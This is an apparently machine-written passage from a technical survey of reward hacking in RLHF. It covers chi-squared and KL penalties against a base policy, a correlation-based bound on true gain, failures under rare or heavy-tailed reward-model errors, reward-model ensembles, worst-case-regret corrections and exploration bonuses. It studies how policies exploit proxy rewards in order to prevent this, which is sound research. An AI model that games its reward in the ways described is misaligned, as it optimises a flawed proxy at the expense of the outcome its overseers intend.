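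Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe Huang and colleagues' work as primarily theoretical and test a chi-squared penalty in more settings. Their base policy serves as the reference model, and they require the surrogate reward to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimisation of the surrogate that makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. Hacking therefore begins later than over-optimisation. In the running example, the true gain starts to fall when the mean passes 1, but hacking begins only when the mean passes 2.

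They prove that the surrogate reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement. A simple bound of this kind follows from the correlation ρ between the two rewards. Measure both in standard deviations under the base policy, and let G be the gain in surrogate reward and D the chi-squared divergence. The part of the surrogate that the true reward does not explain has variance 1 − ρ², so moving to the new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − ρ²)D). The true gain is therefore at least

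(G − √((1 − ρ²)D))/ρ.

In the running example the correlation is 0.82. Among policies that only shift the mean, the one with the highest guaranteed gain has a mean of about 0.87. Its true gain is 0.98, almost the maximum of 1. We can therefore use the correlation to set the distance without knowing the true curve, as long as people can judge enough of the reference model's answers to estimate the correlation.

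Rare errors make that estimate unreliable. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on one in a million answers, where its error is 10,000. The real correlation is 0.1, but a sample of 10,000 answers has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of the errors and so showing a perfect correlation. The bound also fails if the errors have infinite variance. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, for example, the construction from the heavy-tail proof makes the chi-squared divergence go to zero as well.

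Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Many methods instead compare the actions that the policies choose in each situation. A delivery robot that takes one unusual turning and then drives normally differs in a single action, but every street it visits afterwards may be unfamiliar. The distinction matters less for a chatbot, whose own tokens determine the text it sees next.

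The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and chatbot training. In the traffic task, the surrogate was average speed and the true objective was total commuting time. In every environment, penalties on the situations visited led to better true rewards than penalties on actions. In some environments, none of the action penalties tested both prevented reward hacking and allowed much improvement. Chi-squared penalties were usually less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties.

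A team still has to choose that coefficient, which needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker. If it is too large, the policy keeps the base policy's behaviour, including its mistakes. The team also has to train another network to estimate the divergence by distinguishing the two policies' behaviour, so the penalty itself depends on a learned model.

### Ensembles and corrected rewards

Wang and colleagues call KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it leaves the reward model's errors in place, and they argue for correcting the reward instead.

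An ensemble of reward models lowers a score when its members disagree. Suppose three models all give a familiar answer a score of 1, and give an unusual answer scores of 1, 2 and 3. The unusual answer has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves it with 1.18, still above the familiar answer. Subtracting two leaves it with 0.37, below the familiar answer, even if the unusual one is better. The weight on disagreement is therefore another setting that can be too strict. As with ensembles in offline design, subtracting disagreement does not help when all the models make the same error.

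In Wang and colleagues' tests, averaging several reward models gave a peak gold score of 0.94, and subtracting their disagreement gave 1.00, both below ordinary PPO's 1.20. These results are weak evidence against ensembles in general, because Wang and colleagues were benchmarking a rival method and used a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. They took both ensemble methods from earlier work, including a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title describes ensembles as reducing reward hacking without eliminating it.

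Their own method, which minimises worst-case regret, adds a bonus to the reward. Its main setting is an ambiguity budget, the total size of the errors it allows for across all the answers to a prompt. As the budget grows, the ideal policy spreads its probability over more of the answers that compete with the highest-scoring one. With an extremely large budget, the policy gives every possible answer, including nonsense, equally often.

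A budget that is too small gives no protection from a large error. If one answer scores higher than all the others by more than the budget, the ideal policy always gives that answer. With a budget of 2, an error that puts one answer 3 ahead of the rest is enough to cause this. The method therefore suits moderate errors that could change the order of similar answers, but not errors as large as the 10,000 in the opening example.

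Wang and colleagues increase the budget as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grows. They justify this with the bound on average error given above, treating the term that depends on the reference model's errors as a constant. That term becomes infinite when errors are heavy-tailed, and the divergence is then no longer a useful warning. They also used a stronger reward model to estimate the initial budget and tune the other settings. A team without such a model would need human judgements for this. Training with the corrected reward must still be stopped in time, because the gold score could fall once the policy had moved too far.

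Fresh human judgements can correct the reward model where the policy exploits it, but a strict penalty limits which answers people get to judge. Some teams add an exploration bonus, meant to favour answers the policy has rarely tried, to collect more informative labels. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a common form of this bonus has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. Under several other penalties, including chi-squared, it pushes the policy towards answers the reference model gives often. Li, Oh and Li change the bonus to favour answers that are rare under the reference model, and report that this generally improves on training without a bonus.
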